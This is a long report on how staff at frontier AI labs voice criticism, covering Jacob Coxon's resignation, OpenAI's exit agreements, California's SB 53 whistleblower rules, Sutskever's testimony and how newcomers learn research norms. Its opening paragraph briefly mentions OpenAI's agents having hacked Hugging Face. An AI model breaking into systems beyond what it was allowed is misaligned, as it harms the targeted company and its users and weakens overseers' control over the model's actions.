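Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had studied mathematics, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Fortune (2026) suggested that the post spread further than earlier warnings partly because OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

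Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to be first because no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

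If Coxon is right, a new employee at Anthropic could talk freely about human extinction and still find it hard to argue for stopping. Colleagues would agree with her about the risk and conclude that the company should move faster. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates a passage in which he called accepting the race and entering the "endgame" an arrogant gamble that people should not start from a private company's Slack. He told The Wall Street Journal that many colleagues in the industry now used "endgame" and "crunchtime" for the approach to self-improving AI. Such words may encourage people to put off their doubts, since few would want to delay a team in what everyone agrees are its last decisive months.

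His comparison draws on most of three years at OpenAI but only four months at Anthropic. He was new enough at Anthropic to notice what longer-serving staff took for granted, but he had little time to find colleagues who disagreed with the prevailing view. He worked on pre-training at both labs, which makes them easier to compare but tells readers less about other teams.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, although Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. He had moved to Anthropic for its safety reputation and found its efforts sincere, but he expected pressure to race to eventually make companies cut corners. His statement is therefore mainly a protest against the industry's direction, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise.

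Coxon described one norm of candor, writing that executives and senior researchers often sound measured in public and express greater fear in private, according to CTech. Two of his former colleagues soon spoke publicly about these fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

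Their posts are good evidence that senior staff at Anthropic could voice extreme concern publicly and keep their jobs. But they were agreeing with a view that Amodei had often expressed. Their posts don't show whether a junior employee could publicly call the company's strategy arrogant, as Coxon did when he left, and stay employed there.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is unlikely that he was exaggerating the power of the company's technology to raise its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a post accusing both companies of recklessness was not an obvious way to make money from them.

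### Who stayed, and who left quietly

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers had left within months, leaving about 16. He gave no departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, who were also receiving offers from competitors. He thought people were individually giving up, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about AI's risks crucial.

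Kokotajlo still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could continue similar projects. Their experience would help show whether Leike's complaints applied to the company as a whole or to one team's position in it. But a researcher who found a supportive manager after the team dissolved had little reason to write an essay about it, and current employees would have had to consider how managers might react to one.

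Many who stay share the concerns of those who leave. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. At Google, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified AI contracts. Only a handful of people have published resignation statements, so these statements are a poor guide to what most worried employees do. Those who stay may have found the company responsive, needed the salary, or hoped to have more influence from inside.

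Not every critic regretted working at a lab. Kokotajlo said he had learned useful things at OpenAI and probably made a positive difference, and wished only that he had left sooner. Some people who leave also return. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 for Murati's new company, Thinking Machines, and has reportedly returned to OpenAI.

Other researchers have left without public complaint, including French-Owen and Jumper, who both wrote warmly about their former companies. Such accounts are as selective as the critical ones, but they weaken the argument that people leave frontier labs mainly because of broken promises. French-Owen's account is also more informative about daily work than most of the critical ones, because he was not trying to prove that the company had done wrong.

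Sutskever's farewell shows why readers should be careful with friendly statements. Fortune (2024) reported that three days before Leike's thread, he called it an honor to have worked with his colleagues and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman, and his memos were among the documents behind The New Yorker's 2026 investigation. He may have changed his mind about Altman by May 2024, or trusted the rest of the company to do well under a leader he distrusted. He may also have decided that a farewell was the wrong place to say what he thought, at a time when departing employees could lose their shares for criticizing OpenAI.

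## Contracts and court testimony on what staff may say

On May 17, 2024, three days after Sutskever's friendly farewell, the news site Vox reported on the agreement that departing OpenAI employees signed, which its reporter Kelsey Piper had seen. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, they promised not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. These terms gave readers a new reason to doubt friendly farewells from OpenAI.

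Daily life at OpenAI would not have prepared them for this. Aaronson had found the company unusually open about disagreement. A researcher could disagree with her managers for three years and earn their respect for it, then learn only in her last week that OpenAI expected her to stop.

### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, as she completes an agreed period of work, and most people assume that a company cannot take it back afterward. OpenAI's documents gave it a way to try. In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also posts as thezvi, went through the papers that Piper had published. Leaving the company went roughly like this:

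1. The employee's original contract gave her 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims against the company. If she did not sign, she could lose her vested equity.
2. OpenAI sent her a release that also contained the promise not to criticize, a promise not to interfere with its business, and a promise to keep these terms secret. It gave her seven days.
3. If she wanted more time to consult a lawyer, the company might discourage her. OpenAI's own lawyer refused one such request, although the company extended the deadline when people persisted.
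4. If she objected to the threat to cancel her equity, OpenAI could threaten to shut her out of tender offers instead. These are the occasions on which a private company lets staff sell their shares to investors. Without them, she would own something she could not sell.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Someone who drafts employment contracts told Mowshowitz that most of it was standard, but thought seven days was far too short, since 21 is more typical and leaves time to hire a lawyer. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

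The duty of secrecy kept new staff from learning about the agreement's other terms, because nobody who had signed could warn a friend who was about to join. Apparently everyone signed until Kokotajlo refused in 2024.

### What refusing could cost

Piper wrote that a departing employee's vested equity was probably worth millions of dollars. A researcher with $2 million in vested equity would lose all of it if she refused to sign and OpenAI cancelled her equity.

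She may doubt that OpenAI would cancel her equity, but she cannot ask anyone who has tested it. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of cancellation and a 30% chance that OpenAI will only exclude her from tender offers. If equity she cannot sell is worth half its price to her, her expected loss is $700,000 (0.2 × $2 million + 0.3 × $1 million). OpenAI could therefore make refusal expensive without ever canceling anyone's equity.

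In return, she would be free to criticize OpenAI in posts that few people might read. When one reader of Mowshowitz's post called those who had signed greedy, another asked whether anyone would really pay millions for that freedom.

Kokotajlo refused, and Quartz reports that he gave up his equity so that he could criticize the company openly. Sutskever has testified that his own stake rose in value after he left in May 2024, so anyone who forfeited equity that year would also have missed later gains.

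### The reversal

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's May 18 statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in any document. He wrote "This is on me" and said he had not known about the provision. Four days later, Vox published incorporation papers that contained it and that Altman had signed in April 2023. Mowshowitz thought lawyers would not have added such an unusual clause without consulting anyone, though executives do sign many documents without studying them.

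Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and his declaration supported a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He may be right, but he could not directly observe what Altman had read.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. If the message was accurate, OpenAI never canceled Kokotajlo's equity. It also dropped the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released former staff from that promise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", NBC Los Angeles reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering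 a majority of past employees and quotes an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

Mowshowitz doubted that the message would bind OpenAI in court, because the company had not signed new agreements with anyone and still controlled who could sell shares. He also guessed that a few senior people, such as Dario Amodei, had negotiated mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to criticize the other. Such an agreement would help explain why Amodei and Altman were polite about the split for years. But Amodei's blunter remarks in 2026 suggest that any agreement had ended, had never existed, or no longer deterred him.

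### Clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had used similar promises in fewer contracts. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it was removing them and had never tied them to vested equity. An employee who refused to sign might have lost severance pay, but not equity she had already earned.

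McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. A reader replied that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade people to mention the clause. McCandlish then confirmed that people could now say they had signed, even if their contract had forbidden it. So although Anthropic's founders valued candor among colleagues, the company had asked some people to promise not to criticize it and to keep that promise secret.

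Google DeepMind's non-compete clauses have barred some staff from joining a rival for months after resigning and put some senior researchers on paid "garden leave" for a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. One former employee called a year "forever in AI", and Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, complained about the clauses publicly. California courts generally refuse to enforce such terms, so the clauses mainly affect staff elsewhere, including London.

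A non-compete clause can make people more cautious about criticizing a lab, though it does not forbid criticism. Yao criticized Anthropic in the week before he started at Google DeepMind, but a researcher who faces a year without a new job may be more anxious to stay on good terms with her old managers. Her knowledge of the first lab will also be a year old by the time she can compare it with the second.

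### The request for a right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter endorsed by Bengio, Hinton and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, which suggests they feared consequences even after the company had dropped the exit clause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

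The signers asked companies for four commitments:

- Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, so that staff could also raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
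- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signers accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI changed its exit papers within a week of Piper's first article, but creating a culture of open criticism takes much longer than deleting a clause. Managers could still give the best projects to people who never embarrassed them, without any contract mentioning the practice.

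The signers also thought ordinary whistleblower law did too little, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried them were then unregulated. An employee who believed her company was releasing a dangerous model might have had nothing illegal to report.

### What California law now protects

California addressed part of this problem with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists it as in force. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a developer may no longer use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer also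 may not retaliate against the employee for such a report.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also limits covered employees to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

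A researcher who tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would probably qualify for the protections, but Coxon, who worked on pre-training, might not have. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to a California Assembly analysis, so someone in Aaronson's position at OpenAI would not qualify. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that these limits could discourage employees with reasonable concerns from raising them.

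California's general whistleblower law, which applies in every industry, still protects staff outside the covered group who report suspected violations of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new provisions extend this older law and help enforce the act's transparency requirements. An engineer outside the covered group is therefore protected if she reports that her company has broken SB 53, but less protected if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

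The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of these reports, except when a report implicates them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Anthropic supported the bill.

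SB 53 protects less than the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. It does not protect someone who takes concerns to a journalist or posts them on X, as Leike and Coxon did. Nor does it cover most of the disagreements in researchers' accounts, such as Carlini's complaint about publication review or Hitzig's objection to advertising. In those disagreements, staff still depend on what their colleagues and managers will tolerate.

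### Sutskever under oath

A lawsuit can make public what a departing employee would not write in a farewell post. On October 1, 2025, lawyers in Musk's suit questioned Sutskever about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman.

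Sutskever did not send it to Altman. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever sent the directors a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman.

Aaronson's account of leaders arguing on Twitter and Sutskever's account of a secret memo could both be accurate. People at OpenAI may have argued freely about AI and ethics but considered it too dangerous to question the chief executive's honesty in front of him. If Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, thought it was too dangerous, a new researcher had little reason to feel safer doing it.

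Sutskever also expected discretion from others. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an independent director, published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and at one point supported removing her. People at a university would probably have debated whether her comparison was correct, but Sutskever was judging whether a board member should have published it.

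He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, but they rebelled. Even after nearly eight years at the company, he had not realized how loyal they were to Altman.

The memo was also less rigorous than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her claims with several of the people involved, and when a lawyer asked why, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He later called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He did have direct knowledge of one episode. He said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would operate.

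Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, so the memo and her trial testimony, which Bloomberg Government reported, are not two independent accounts. His claim that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati also came from Murati, so it is not independent of her account either.

Sutskever confirmed the memo when he testified at the trial in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner testified by video that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight.

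Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of its chief executive more credible.

### Achiam's trophy

Court testimony also explained the trophy that Amodei and Luan gave Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017. In February 2018, Musk, who was leaving OpenAI, told a meeting of 50 to 60 employees that Tesla would soon compete with it for engineers, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). He wanted to develop AGI quickly in case another company developed it first and misused it. Achiam interrupted to object, which led to Musk's insult.

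Piedmont Exedra reported that Achiam received the trophy at the next staff meeting. Everyone who attended both meetings would therefore have seen the insult and then the reward.

But Musk was on his way out, and the colleagues who presented the trophy agreed with Achiam. Staff could not infer from the trophy how OpenAI would treat someone for challenging a founder who was staying, or for criticizing a project that Amodei favored. The secrecy around Sutskever's memo five years later suggests that such a challenge could feel very different from Achiam's.

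Musk denied under oath that the exchange took place (The Verge, 2026). The trophy makes Achiam's version more likely, since his colleagues probably wouldn't have had it engraved if nothing had happened, but it doesn't establish Musk's exact words. Achiam is now OpenAI's chief futurist, and he went on to testify in support of its current leaders.

Witnesses under oath can be prosecuted for lying and cross-examined on details, but lawyers choose the subjects they testify about. Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to hear that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's wanted them to hear that Musk had been careless about safety. Neither side needed testimony from a researcher who waited four months for permission to publish, or from one whose manager patiently answered her objections. The trial record therefore contains much more about conflicts among executives than about what ordinary researchers could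 say to one another.

### Criticism that the contracts kept out

OpenAI's exit agreements probably discouraged mild criticism most. A researcher who thought the company might cause a catastrophe could decide, as Kokotajlo did, that speaking freely was worth risking their equity, but one who only thought publication review was too slow would be unlikely to risk $700,000 to say so. If so, public statements from the years before May 2024 would include friendly farewells and grave warnings, but few of the moderate complaints that best describe daily work.

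Brundage and French-Owen both left OpenAI after it changed its exit papers, and both wrote essays that mixed praise with specific criticism. Two essays are too few to show that the change is why they wrote this way, and both men had other reasons to be fair to a company they had liked.

Anthropic's clauses may have kept a different group of former employees from speaking. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, not to people who resign for another job. The former employees most likely to have signed may therefore have had some of the worst experiences at the company. Most of the detailed accounts of Anthropic come from current employees or people who chose to leave.

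A writer can help readers by disclosing what she has signed, as Aaronson did in 2024. Some readers of Mowshowitz's post published dated statements that they had signed no agreement whose existence they had to hide. Anyone who later signs one is supposed to take the statement down. The method relies on courts being much less likely to make someone keep publishing a statement that has become false than to forbid her from mentioning an agreement.

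## How newcomers learn the norms

Contracts and whistleblower laws limit what lab staff may say, but a new researcher still has to find out how her colleagues expect her to work. Employers in other industries have long seen graduates struggle with this. Two theories from the late 1970s offer explanations, one based on how newcomers interpret what they find and the other on how organizations choose to receive them.

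### Surprise, and the people who can explain it

In the 1970s, growing numbers of American graduates were quitting their first career jobs within 18 months. Researchers had tried giving recruits realistic booklets about the company and the job. In *Organizational Entry* (1979), Louis argued that better information would solve only part of the problem, because people have no conscious expectations about things they take for granted. One recruit did not realize how much windows mattered until after a week in a room without any. Louis published her theory in a journal as *Surprise and Sense Making* (1980).

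She distinguished between changes, contrasts and surprises. A change is a difference anyone could record, such as a new title or salary. A contrast is a difference that a particular newcomer notices, so a former professor and a former startup founder may notice different things in the same office. A surprise is a mismatch between what people expected and what they found, and it can concern themselves as well as the job. One recruit had wanted a job with a lot of freedom but disliked having so much of it. Another had known about the overtime but had not foreseen how exhausting a month of 65-hour weeks would be. Similarly, a lab may truthfully warn recruits about late nights before a launch and still leave them unprepared.

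Surprises make people look for explanations. Suppose a new researcher posts a draft and nobody comments for three days. She decides that her colleagues think the work is poor, drops the project, and from then on takes silence to mean disapproval. If her colleagues were only busy with a model release, she has inferred a norm that doesn't exist.

Insiders make this mistake less often because they usually know what to expect, remember similar cases, and can ask one another whether their interpretation is right. Newcomers tend to use meanings they learned elsewhere, often without realizing it. Louis gave the example of "take initiative", which can mean one thing at school and another at work. A doctoral student may think it means choosing her own topic, while a lab manager may mean fixing a fault in another team's code.

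Newcomers can also misunderstand what counts as "work". In *Lessons Learned from two years as a Data Scientist*, Drain describes a roommate who joined Microsoft as a program manager. For several months he was frustrated by meetings that seemed to keep him from starting his job, until he realized that the meetings were his job.

Louis thought newcomers needed colleagues besides their boss who could explain the norms, and an early appraisal to correct their guesses about how well they were doing. She considered secrecy and a "sink or swim" attitude harmful because they cut newcomers off from information. A frontier lab has stronger reasons for secrecy than most employers had in 1979, but secrecy harms newcomers in the same way. For example, a researcher who cannot see another team's messages cannot find out why that team abandoned the method she is about to try.

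According to Louis, newcomers typically took six to ten months to learn how a new workplace operates. Zellers wrote after half a year at OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic after four months, so both may still have been learning when they formed their views. But Coxon had an advantage because he had done similar work at OpenAI, and Louis expected a move between similar jobs to involve fewer changes than a move from school to work.

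### Six choices in receiving a newcomer

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a working paper published in 1979, describes pairs of opposite tactics that organizations use to bring people into a role and predicts which would make newcomers more likely to innovate. The table applies six of these pairs to a typical American doctoral program and to a frontier lab. The lab column relies mainly on French-Owen's account of OpenAI and the accounts of Anthropic, so it may not fit every team.

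| Choice | Doctoral program | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Collective (newcomers train together) or individual | Together in courses, then singly | Mostly singly, within a team |
| Formal (training apart from regular staff) or informal | Courses and exams, then work with an adviser | Mostly on the job, with some courses and talks |
| Sequential (known steps toward a role) or random | Sequential: courses, proposal, thesis | Closer to random, since roles change often |
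| Fixed (known timetable) or variable | Variable: up to seven years | Variable |
| Serial (someone who has held the role guides the newcomer) or disjunctive | Serial: the adviser once wrote a thesis | Often disjunctive, since the job may be new |
| Investiture (accepting who newcomers already are) or divestiture (remaking them) | Mixed | Mostly investiture, since labs hire for existing skills |

After the first years of courses, a doctoral student may find her program quite similar to a frontier AI lab. In both, she learns by working and doesn't know exactly when she will advance. They differ more in who can guide her. Her adviser has written a thesis and supervised other students, whereas a lab may hire her for a job that nobody held a year earlier.

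Investiture is the hardest to judge. Anthropic hired Yao as a physicist and seems to have valued his training, but a lab may also expect a former academic to stop caring about first authorship. Older research would not have helped much with such cases. According to an AcaWiki summary of *Doing new things in old ways*, Van Maanen (1983) wrote that most studies of socialization had described institutions that erase differences between recruits, even though many organizations choose people for their distinctive talents.

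Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months after they started new jobs. Those whose employers gave them a more structured start were less confused about their roles, less stressed and less likely to want to leave. But they also made fewer attempts to change how the job was done and rated their own performance lower.

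If labs work the same way, a more structured welcome might help new researchers feel settled but make them less likely to challenge established methods. This is far from certain, because the graduates reported on themselves, and people who like to do things their own way may have chosen employers with little structure. A researcher could also benefit from a structured introduction to a lab's computing systems and still have complete freedom over her ideas.

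### Questions, pairing and documents

Researchers can begin learning a lab's norms before they join, as Carlini did in long conversations with Anthropic's staff. This works best for norms a candidate already knows to question. Carlini had fought with publication review for years, so he knew what to ask. A new graduate might ask about salary and computing power but not think to ask who can stop a project.

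Working beside a colleague can answer questions that a newcomer would not have asked. Drain, who had joined Anthropic from Microsoft two months earlier, found colleagues very willing to pair up to write code. Anthropic allowed recurring meetings on only three days a week, to give people long periods without interruption, but did not count pair programming as a meeting. A newcomer who knew only the written schedule might have avoided asking for help on the other days, even though colleagues would have been happy to give it.

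Working in pairs helped most when one person knew much more than the other about a process that was poorly documented or hard to debug. It helped little with routine work or problems new to both people. Pairing probably passes on norms as well as technical knowledge. A newcomer fixing a bug with a colleague can see which warnings the colleague ignores, how long he searches before asking someone else, and when he decides the code is good enough.

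Internal documents and Slack messages let Drain learn from people she has never met. She also mentions that Anthropic kept its code in one shared repository, which made colleagues' code easier to reuse. The linguist Kotek, who moved from academia to the technology industry, advises newcomers to start from existing documentation or code and ask questions when they get stuck. She found that nobody expected her to know everything, because someone nearby usually knew the system she needed.

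This advice may be hard for a former doctoral student to follow. Her thesis had to show what she could do alone, so asking a colleague to read an error log might feel like admitting she is not good enough. But in a lab, spending two days on a problem a colleague could solve in ten minutes may look worse than asking for help.

Newcomers also get frequent feedback through messages. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that people at work learn from many small signals, such as weekly meetings with a manager and encouragement to "work in the open". He was comparing how people and AI models learn, and did not say which norms he had learned this way. But newcomers could plausibly learn norms like this, because if a researcher posts her plans every day, a colleague can object to an experiment before she spends the week on it.

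### Praise and correction

Colleagues also teach norms through what they praise, as with Achiam's trophy at OpenAI and the hearts on Turner's posts at Google DeepMind. Even an outsider can learn something by watching for a few weeks. In *chase capability*, Mukherjee describes a month as an intern at the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, where he watched people build research around a goal. What he saw strengthened his belief in advice he had read about working this way.

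Public praise can mislead newcomers because it favors work that people can see. When a team launches a product after seven weeks of late nights, colleagues congratulate them in a channel that thousands of employees can read. If an engineer finds a flaw that delays a launch by a month, perhaps only her manager thanks her. A newcomer reading the channel could conclude that the company values speed more than it does.

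Breaking a norm can teach it quickly if someone explains the mistake. Software sometimes corrects a mistake without explaining it. Anthropic allowed code into the main version only if it passed every test. It also used programs that standardized code formatting, and Drain struggled for several weeks before discovering that running one could undo another's formatting. A colleague who had seen the problem before could probably have explained it in a minute.

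Colleagues may also notice a newcomer's mistake and say nothing. Kotek says a theory that fails to explain 2% of the data is wrong, whereas an engineering solution that covers 98% of cases may be excellent. Repeatedly objecting that a language system doesn't work the way people do "might get you marked as someone who doesn't prioritize the right things." If nobody tells a linguist this, she may notice only that colleagues have stopped inviting her to discussions, and blame her status or background.

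Kotek does not say whether anyone marked her in this way, and she was not writing about a frontier lab. She also allows for exceptions to the 98% standard. For example, a general repair may be necessary if the remaining 2% of failures mostly affect one group of users. A newcomer therefore has to learn when an objection from theory matters, which is harder than learning never to raise one.

Researchers rarely publish accounts of a colleague correcting them. Such stories can be embarrassing and may involve confidential work, so having few published examples is poor evidence that correction is rare.

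### What Schulman's guide teaches

Some experienced researchers have tried to write down what they would otherwise explain in person. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* in December 2017 for the OpenAI Fellows program and later published it (Schulman, 2020). He considers the ability to choose good problems, which researchers call "taste", more important than technical skill.

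He recommends starting from a goal instead of an idea. In idea-driven research, a researcher reads a paper on how to do X and thinks of a way to do it better. Thousands of people read the same papers, so somebody else may well have the same idea first. In goal-driven research, she chooses something AI cannot yet do, tries existing methods, and develops new ones where they fail. This is more likely to lead her to questions others are not asking, and it lets several people work on different parts of one problem.

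As a doctoral student, Schulman wanted a simulated robot to learn to run. Meanwhile, DeepMind used a method called Q-learning to play Atari games, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided it did not suit his robot, so he continued with another approach. That work led to PPO, one of his best-known methods. The example is persuasive but selective, because a student who ignored the same trend and failed would be unlikely to write a guide.

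In the guide, Schulman also writes that nobody will use a small improvement unless it is simple. A 10% gain might justify two lines of code, and a 50% gain might justify ten. The numbers are only illustrative, but a student might not learn this standard from reviewers, who can reward complexity. Schulman also recommends writing down ideas and results every day and reviewing them every week or two, which he did for five years as a student and two at OpenAI.

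Schulman's advice about persistence is harder to apply. He thought researchers more often switched projects too readily than stayed with them too long. A researcher looking back over several months should find that she spent most of her time on projects that produced something, such as a paper or blog post. Yet labs expect researchers to drop a method when a colleague finds a better one. Both norms can make sense, because a researcher can keep the same goal for a year while changing methods every week. But she can't learn from the guide whether the method she has spent a month on will never work or needs only a small correction.

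Schulman also assumes that the reader largely chooses her own problems. He does not discuss how to get computing time, how to object to a manager's plan or what to do if the company won't let her publish. Leaving these topics out is understandable in a 2017 research guide, but they include much of what surprised people who later wrote about labs.

### Taste, criteria and papers

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, tried to help people practice research taste. In the interview *chris olah on working at top ai labs without an undergrad*, he separates taste from technique, which includes training models and writing good code, and says taste is probably harder to develop. *Research Taste Exercises*, which he posted in 2021, explains that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers learn only a few times a year whether they chose a good one.

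An experienced colleague can give a newcomer feedback sooner than experiments can. Suppose a new researcher has ten ideas that would each take two months to test. Testing them one after another would take 20 months, but if she and a colleague each rank them, they can discuss every disagreement in an afternoon. The colleague may be wrong, and she may just learn to copy his preferences, as Irving feared that people in labs do, but she would at least find out what those preferences are.

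Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote down the criteria he gives his collaborators. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) covers only his own kind of work, mainly experiments on language models. He says the weight of each criterion depends on a person's role, skills and seniority. He generally steers people toward work that suits their strengths, and a junior collaborator may begin with a project he has already scoped.

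A list like this lets a newcomer on his team read what he values before he judges her work. But she still needs him to tell her how he weighs the criteria in her case, and another Anthropic manager may not use the same list.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recommends that a paper make only a few specific claims. A student can check her own draft for this, but she may need a colleague to tell her whether the claims are interesting.

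Many researchers publish such guides because universities and conferences teach other lessons just as strongly. Wei says in *Practicing AI research* that when he started out, he wanted as many conference acceptances as possible. This was an academic norm that he later had to partly unlearn. He thinks the goal is fine for getting into a doctoral program or finding a job, but that he took it too far and did some incremental work in 2021 as a result.

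### Fellowships and residencies

Programs for newcomers combine written advice with supervised work. The OpenAI Fellows had Schulman's guide, but in it he advised readers to join a research group if possible, to "absorb their experiences as well as your own." He thought a few groups produced a disproportionate share of important results because their members shared more expertise, not because they were much smarter.

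MATS pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. Anthropic has its own fellowship. Bricken told Patel that MATS was great and that the Anthropic fellowship was going really well, though he was encouraging listeners to enter his field and works for a company that hires from it. He also said some colleagues had come from completely different fields, so newcomers don't need to have studied AI for years.

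In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, a fellowship is more collective than an ordinary lab job, because fellows begin together, and more serial, because each has a mentor who already does the work. Fellows can compare notes and discover that a mentor's confusing comment is just his personal style. Fellows who work outside a lab's internal systems can learn how a mentor judges an experiment but may never see how teams compete for chips.

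The share of fellows whom labs later hire is an imperfect measure of what these programs teach. Selective programs admit people whom labs might have hired anyway, and a mentor's recommendation can get a fellow a job even if she learned little. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission would better estimate a program's effect on hiring. To find out whether a program taught norms, researchers would also need to ask new employees and their managers what surprised them in the first months.

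### What text can and cannot teach

Text can give people words for something they have half noticed. In *Personal Research Goals*, Gordon (2020), then a doctoral student, is grateful to Schulman for putting into words the difference between idea-driven and goal-driven research, which he had spent a year and a half working out. Schulman's guide might have saved him much of that time if he had read it at the start, but it might also have meant little to him before he had experienced the problem. After reading it, he was still trying to work out his own research taste.

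Norms about visible actions seem easiest to learn from text. A newcomer can read that she should keep a notebook, post drafts early or run the tests before sharing code, and then check for herself whether she has done it.

Norms about degree are harder to learn. A newcomer can read in a guide that she should share unfinished work, but she needs a colleague to tell her that a particular draft is too rough to be worth reading. She also needs colleagues' help to judge how long to persist with a method, how much evidence justifies a larger experiment, and how bluntly to criticize a senior researcher's plan. Each depends on the people involved and on how serious a mistake would be. Bricken told Patel about a similar problem. As an undergraduate, he could spend a long time lost in a proof and see where he had gone wrong only after talking to a teaching assistant.

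Norms that contradict a written policy may be impossible to learn from official text. A DeepMind researcher would not learn from any handbook how Carlini got his papers approved, but a colleague might tell her privately and warn her not to try it.

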